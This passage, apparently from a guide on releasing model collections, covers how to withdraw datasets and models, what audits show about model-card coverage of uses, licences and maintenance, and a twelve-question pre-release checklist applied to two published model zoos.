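The old terms can matter even when both licences are open, because OpenMDW-1.1 has the disputed clause on copyright suits, which Apache 2.0 lacks. The version history should therefore record when each licence applied, and describing the new licence as an additional option is clearest. Anyone else who contributed networks needs to agree to the change unless they gave permission in advance.

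### What happened to withdrawn datasets

The best evidence on withdrawal comes from datasets of photographs. Luccioni and colleagues studied six that their creators had fully or partly withdrawn. Three disappeared from their websites, which gave no explanation. One of these was MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of faces from the web, which Microsoft deleted in April 2019 after critics showed that it included private individuals who had not consented. Microsoft told the Financial Times that the "research challenge is over". Within two months, someone had uploaded the dataset to Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site. Of the six withdrawals, only that of 80 Million Tiny Images included a public request to stop using the dataset and delete any copies.

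Peng and colleagues measured how much people used such datasets after withdrawal. They sampled 946 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, Labeled Faces in the Wild, DukeMTMC (recordings of people on a university campus, also withdrawn in April 2019) or datasets and models derived from these three, and recorded which papers actually used the data. The samples covered about a fifth of the papers for each withdrawn dataset. In them, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times, which suggests totals of roughly 270 and 365. Some of that research probably began before the withdrawal, but the figures also leave out any use by companies that published nothing.

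Most of this use was through derived datasets and models. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, but two datasets containing its images were still available. The official licences had disappeared with the websites, so researchers could no longer check the terms there.

Withdrawn models also survive as copies. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users uploaded some of Civitai's models of real people to Hugging Face, where they also shared a tool for copying models in batches. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from its original Hugging Face repository in 2024, copies of the weights remained elsewhere, but users lost the official page and the address written into many programs.

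### How to withdraw a collection

A withdrawal ends official distribution and tells people what to do, but it can't recall the files. Luccioni and colleagues propose a deprecation report that covers the reasons, the plan for carrying out the withdrawal, appeals, the timetable, later access and a check by conferences that papers don't use the data. For a model collection, the process could look like this:

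1. Write down the grounds and the models they affect. Possible grounds include a serious technical fault, a legal claim, harm to people, or the lack of anyone to maintain the collection. If only 20 models are affected, withdraw those 20.
2. Decide how much notice to give. In an invented example about a dataset of faces, Luccioni and colleagues allow 30 days between the announcement and the removal. If the models are dangerous, close access first and explain immediately afterwards.
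3. Let users object. In the same example they have 30 days to ask for continued use or more time, and the laboratory answers within 15 days.
4. Replace the files with a page at the same DOI. Keep the description, the licence, the lineage and, if it is safe, the table of settings and results.
5. Write to known users and to anyone who hosts a copy, and ask the hosts to link to the report.
6. Keep one closed copy if the law allows it, and state who may apply to use it and for what.

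A notice on a web page may not reach people whose programs load a model automatically. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied open source applications that moved away from commercial language models after the companies announced the models' retirement. The companies gave between two weeks and a year of notice, yet an estimated 82 per cent of the changes came after the shutdown, when the applications had already begun to fail. Software that uses downloaded weights keeps working after the model is withdrawn, so its owner may never learn of the withdrawal. The releaser's loading code can check a list of withdrawn models and print a warning.

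The page that replaces the files could contain a notice like this:

> We withdrew the 40 networks in the folder "faces" on 3 March 2028 because people can use them to reconstruct photographs from the training data. We ask you to stop using them and to delete your copies, along with any models you made from them. The other 960 networks are not affected. The table of settings and test results for all 1,000 is still available below. Researchers who need the withdrawn networks to check a published result can write to the address in CONTACT.

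### Derived models and abandoned collections

Whether people should also stop using derived models depends on why the releaser withdrew the originals. If someone recorded the wrong learning rate, models fine-tuned from the affected network still work as before. If the network has a hidden trigger or reveals private photographs, models derived from it may have the same problem, and the releaser should tell the owners of those models to test or delete them. Sometimes the law requires deletion. Luccioni and colleagues describe a settlement in which the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Ever delete the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' pictures.

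Withdrawing a single model can affect many others. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traces 98,436 of 109,211 models back to 161 base models. A withdrawn model's descendants are hard to find because 74.2 per cent of the 2.75 million model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 had no information about their model family (*TensorDex*, 2026). Deleting a model's page makes this worse by leaving a gap in the family tree, as *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) notes, so the lineage record should stay online after the weights are removed. The releaser can also ask users, at the time of release, to report any derived models they publish.

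Some collections will develop serious problems after everyone responsible has left. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that government agencies, industry bodies or public-interest groups should be able to declare an abandoned benchmark deprecated and publish lists of such cases. Because these groups have their own motives, they would have to explain their decisions in more detail than the original developers would. They may not be able to remove the files, but reviewers could check a paper's sources against the list. Luccioni and colleagues also want a central list, run by a major conference or professional body. In the meantime, they pointed researchers to Papers with Code, a website that marked MS-Celeb-1M as deprecated. That site closed in 2025, so any future list will need its own maintenance plan.

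## Checking a documentation section before release

Somebody should check the draft's coverage of uses, licences, hosting and maintenance before the files go public. Audits of published documentation are a good guide to what the draft is likely to lack. Most examine cards for single models on Hugging Face, so they are only indirect evidence about collections. Still, they agree on the main weakness, which is that developers describe how they trained a model far more often than what it is unsuitable for.

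### What audits find missing

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the usual baseline. It covers 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2022, of which 32,111 (43 per cent) had a card. Those models received 90.5 per cent of all downloads, so most models without a card had few users. Keyword searches found a training section in 74.3 per cent of the cards, but a limitations section in only 17.4 per cent and an evaluation section in 15.4 per cent.

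A section on uses may still lack warnings. Of the uses sections that developers had filled in, 58.2 per cent described what the model was for, but only 8.1 per cent covered misuse or out-of-scope use. Automation may help, because developers seem more likely to publish information when software fills it in for them. Only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and tools that write part of the card automatically produced 542 of those sections.

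Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 categories, marking each category as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90 per cent of the cards covered architecture, evaluation and computing requirements. Roughly 60 per cent covered out-of-scope uses, which is much better than one would expect from the 2022 figures, although many entries on safety and bias were superficial. The cards used 947 different section names, and usage information appeared under 97 of them.

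The largest of the recent audits used a different kind of document, the AI bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, including its datasets and licence. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. A licence appeared in 73.1 per cent of the lists, training datasets in 39.4 per cent, technical limitations in 16.7 per cent and a safety-risk assessment in 9.8 per cent. Nearly every list had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

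Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 that were on Hugging Face in February 2026. They also looked closely at 18 popular model cards, and a keyword check found a section on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of them. A card needed only one of these topics to count, so the 12 may include cards that cover limitations but not intended uses. With only 18 cards, the true share among popular models could be anywhere from roughly 44 to 84 per cent.

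Puhlfürß and colleagues read ten cards closely and found a similar imbalance. All ten described the data, the training or the results, but none explained how the developers would keep checking the model's accuracy after release.

Audits of dataset cards are also relevant because researchers release a model collection as a dataset. *Navigating Dataset Documentation in ML* covers 7,433 cards. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, it found documentation for 86 per cent of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but only 7.9 per cent of datasets with no downloads. But they also cite a study by Kapitsaki of 11,682 popular dataset cards, of which only 3.5 per cent described the source data and 6.8 per cent had a section on bias and limitations.

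None of the four main model audits has a category for how long the files will stay available or who will correct them. A releaser therefore can't rely on an existing scoring system to check hosting and maintenance. The scorecard Mamirov and colleagues propose doesn't even have a line for the licence, so a developer could get full marks without specifying one.

### Why the figures disagree

Published figures for the share of models with a licence range from 8 to 85 per cent. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (González, Franch and colleagues, 2025) collects three of them, from studies by Horwitz, Suryani and Stalnaker and their colleagues. The table adds three more.

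| Share with a licence | Group and measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 63,000 Hugging Face models with licence information | Horwitz and colleagues, cited by González and colleagues |
| Nearly a third | Model cards with licence information, across Hugging Face | Suryani and colleagues, cited by González and colleagues |
| 37.8% | Hugging Face models with a machine-readable licence | Stalnaker and colleagues, cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues |
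| 62.5% | Hugging Face models under an open-source licence | Stalnaker and colleagues, cited by González and colleagues |
| 73.1% | Models with more than 100 downloads | Erfan and colleagues |
| 85.0% | The 500 most downloaded models | Chae and colleagues |

The figures at the bottom of the table are high because they cover widely used models, which tend to have better documentation. The two figures from Stalnaker and colleagues seem to conflict, because the share of models with an open-source licence can't exceed the share with any licence. The larger figure, 62.5 per cent, is probably a share of only the models that declare a licence, or else it includes licences that a program can't read.

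The choice of denominator can change a result just as much. In data from one website in a single month, Liang and colleagues found limitations sections in 17.4 per cent of cards, about 7.5 per cent of all the repositories they collected (most had no card), and 39 per cent of the 100 most downloaded models.

Copied cards distort the counts further. When González and colleagues looked for models relevant to software engineering, only 52.1 per cent of the candidates had a distinct card. One image model had 715 near-duplicates. If its owner had left out the licence, an audit that counts every repository could have recorded that omission more than 700 times.

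Erfan and colleagues found no entries for intended use, ethical considerations or performance metrics in any of their 97,940 lists. This almost certainly results from the program that generated the lists, because developers do write such text. For example, Wu and colleagues describe a popular card, for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, with sections on intended use, misuse and out-of-scope use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. They compared 100 of the lists with the program's own score reports, but this could only show that they had copied the scores correctly, not whether the program had missed any text.

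Anyone who uses an automatic checker should first try it on a document known to contain the right answers. It also helps to put the intended uses under a plain heading such as "Uses" and repeat them in the metadata file, where software is more likely to find them.

### Whether better documentation changes what people do

The best evidence comes from a small trial by Liang and colleagues. They chose 42 fairly popular models whose cards were missing or had no more than 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card of roughly 600 words for each model, spending about 40 minutes on each. They added 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They then compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models that received no new card.

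In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent for models with new cards and 2.4 per cent for those without, so the cards made no visible difference. In the second, downloads rose by 29.0 per cent for models with new cards (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because the holiday, on 24 November, fell within the three weeks after both uploads, and the comparison models were subject to the same holiday. Chance is at least as plausible with groups this small. The trial is a reason to think that a good card might attract users, but a larger trial would be needed to be confident.

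Wu and colleagues found that popular models, as ranked by downloads, had longer cards, with a median of 451 words compared with 234 for unpopular models. Card length was also the most useful of 26 features for predicting which group a model belonged to. They make no causal claim, because a well-known company can produce both a good model and a good card, and people may improve a card after the model becomes popular.

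Download counts are also a poor measure of much of what this documentation is meant to do. A warning that a tiny classifier is unsuitable for products should prevent some downloads, and automated scripts add to the count without anyone reading the card. None of these studies measured whether people avoided a bad test set, obeyed a licence or stopped using a withdrawn model. Liu and colleagues found poor documentation discussed in 72 of the 662 threads they labelled, which is some evidence that users notice it. This shows a demand for better instructions, but not what happens when developers supply them.

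A useful experiment would be to give researchers a model zoo's documentation at random, either with or without the warning about shared seeds, and count how many in each group design a sound test. Until someone does this, the case for careful documentation rests mostly on the common-sense point that users can't account for shared starting weights they don't know about. Writing the documentation also takes little time compared with training thousands of models. If one card takes 40 minutes, a single statement for a whole collection may take a few days.

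### Twelve questions for the draft

Someone who did not help build the collection should check the draft. They should use an ordinary computer outside the university's network and log in to the host only if the release is gated. For each question, they copy out the sentence that answers it. If no sentence does, the draft fails that question, even if everyone in the laboratory knows the answer. A heading with nothing useful under it also fails, for the same reason that a filled description field meant little in the bills of materials.

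| Question | What a pass looks like | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What does the collection contain? | Counts of runs, checkpoints and architectures that add up and match the files | One large total that nobody can break down |
| 2. What is it for? | A named task, a result, and the models that produced it | "Research on neural networks" |
| 3. What is it not for? | Entries marked as untested, known to fail or harmful, each with a reason | No entries, or a general request not to misuse the models |
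| 4. Can users build a fair test set? | A recommended split, and a record of which models share a parent or starting weights | Advice to split the files at random |
| 5. Which licence covers each file? | A named licence and version for every folder, with the full text | "Publicly available" |
| 6. Which terms came with the sources? | A row for every dataset and base model, including "no licence found" | Names of the datasets without their terms |
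| 7. Can a stranger download everything? | Every listed file arrives and matches its checksum | An empty repository, or a sample in place of the collection |
| 8. Does a model load and work? | The instructions produce the stated output for a test input | The checker has to ask the authors for help |
| 9. Can a paper cite the exact version? | A DOI or commit hash for that version | Only the address of a project website |
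| 10. How long will the files stay? | The host's own commitment, and a dated promise about what the authors control | A promise that the authors make on the host's behalf |
| 11. Who deals with problems? | A responsible role, a working address, a time limit, and a plan for errors and withdrawal | "We will maintain the dataset" |
| 12. Do all the descriptions agree? | The same counts, licence and version in the paper, on the host's page and in the metadata | A reader has to guess which one is right |

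A team should postpone the release if the draft fails question 5 or 6, because people may rely on a wrong licence before anyone corrects it. It should also postpone the release if the draft fails question 3 and some of the models are dangerous. If the draft fails question 7, the team has reason to delay announcing the paper, since readers will otherwise plan experiments around files they can't get. A missing time limit for replies is less urgent, and the team can add it a week after the release without harming anyone.

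If a question does not apply, the documentation should include the reason. For example, "We trained every network from scratch, so there are no base models" fully answers half of question 6. Without that sentence, a lawyer could not tell whether the authors had forgotten the question.

Software can do part of this work. A short script can compare checksums, test links and check that the licence name is the same everywhere. A language model can search the draft for answers to the other questions, provided it has to quote the sentence it relies on. In a similar approach by Mamirov and colleagues, a program searches the web for a model's documentation and three language models grade it by majority vote. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. But all three graders work from the same search results, so the vote can't correct for a document the search missed. Questions 7 and 8 also require a person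 or program to download and run the models.

### Applying the questions to published collections

*Model Zoos* and the vision transformer zoo of Falk and colleagues make a good test because other researchers have since tried to use both. The table lists what the two papers state. For the vision transformer paper, it covers the abstract, the introduction and the description of how the zoo was built, where most readers would look first.

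| Element | *Model Zoos* (2022) | Falk and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Four broad areas of research, with benchmarks for some | Tracing lineage and averaging weights, with experiments on both |
| Out-of-scope uses | None listed | No list, but a note that diversity came before performance |
| Licence | CC BY 4.0 for the whole release | None named |
| Host | Zenodo, with a project website | A GitHub repository |
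| Retention | At least 20 years | No period given |
| Maintenance | The authors "will maintain the datasets" and invite others to help | No plan given |
| Main omissions | Terms of the bundled images, time limits for replies, a successor | Licence, other people's terms, retention, maintainer |

*Model Zoos* has most of the required elements, but several are inadequate. The label on the images and the 20-year promise are the most serious problems, for the reasons given in the sections on restrictions and hosting.

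Question 1 is more interesting, because the conflicting checkpoint totals do turn out to add up. The Zenodo figure is the 47,360 small networks with 51 checkpoints each. The three groups of 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained for 50, 60 and 60 epochs, and one checkpoint per epoch adds exactly 170,000. This works only if these networks have no checkpoint from before training, although the paper describes such a checkpoint as part of every run. The rest are the copies from which the authors removed less important weights, with 25 checkpoints each. The full sum would fit on one line:

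47,360 × 51 + 1,000 × (50 + 60 + 60) + 50,360 × 25 = 3,844,360

A checker who asked for that line before release would have spared users the puzzle.

*Model Zoos* fails question 3 because the relevant information is missing from its list of intended uses. In describing its design, the paper states that fixed seeds lead to "repetitions of the starting point in weight space". It also cites earlier researchers who argued against reusing seeds because information can leak from the training models to the test models. Moving two sentences into the list would have been enough to pass. The paper does better on question 4 because it provides a fixed split by training run, though the shared seeds weaken that split for some zoos.

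The vision transformer paper gives stronger evidence for its uses. Besides lineage, Falk and colleagues tested weight averaging, which combines several networks into one by taking the mean of each weight. Averaging the last five epochs of a run generally improved accuracy. Averaging models that differed only in the seed sometimes helped, but averaging models that differed in one other training setting nearly always reduced accuracy. These results are well suited to a uses statement because they show both when the method works and when it fails.

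The same paper is much weaker on terms and access. A licence file in the repository or an appendix would help, but the main description doesn't direct readers to one. It names ImageNet and CIFAR-100 as the training data without mentioning their terms. The weights are also probably not stored on GitHub. A ViT-S network has about 22 million weights, so the final checkpoints of 250 models take up around 22 gigabytes, far more than a code repository should normally hold. If the files are hosted elsewhere, the paper should name the host.

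The two collections also differ in what people can download. The Zenodo record for the STL10 part of *Model Zoos* has a checksum for every file, so that part of the release is easy to verify. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues could find only a small subset of the 250 vision transformers. A release can fail question 7 even if the link in its abstract works, so the checker has to count the files as well as open the page.

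*A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) is a helpful comparison for the first question. Its criticism of earlier zoos is a reminder that even correct counts don't show how varied the models are, so documentation should also explain which differences in behaviour the sample was designed to cover. But a well-designed sample can still have an unclear licence or no maintainer, so questions 5 to 12 apply to the 2025 collection too.

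### Rewriting the weakest statement

The vision transformer statement is the weaker of the two on licence, hosting and upkeep. The version below assumes that the authors upload the final checkpoints of all 250 models to Zenodo and that their laboratory accepts the commitments. The licences, dates and file names are suggestions.

> This collection contains 250 ViT-S image classifiers and feature extractors: ten base models trained on ImageNet-1k, and 24 models fine-tuned from each on CIFAR-100. It is for testing methods that trace model lineage or average model weights. We kept poor performers on purpose and advise against using the models in products. Tests on new families should keep each base model and its descendants in the same set. The weights and logs are under CDLA-Permissive-2.0 and the code is under Apache 2.0. We do not include the training images. Their terms are in SOURCES, and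 it is unsettled whether those terms affect the weights. Zenodo holds the final checkpoints under the DOI in README and intends to keep them for as long as the repository exists. Until December 2029, our data manager will answer messages to the address in CONTACT within 30 days and list errors in ERRATA. We will then renew this commitment or mark the collection "no longer maintained".

The statement is short because the details are in other files, so the checker has to open those too. SOURCES should include the ImageNet terms, and the table of models should list each model's parent, seed and settings. README needs a working example for question 8. It should also include the results on averaging, so that users know which combinations of models tend to lose accuracy.

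The authors should publish this text only after the upload is complete. A draft can pass every wording check before the files are uploaded, so the checker should repeat questions 7 to 9 against the public record.
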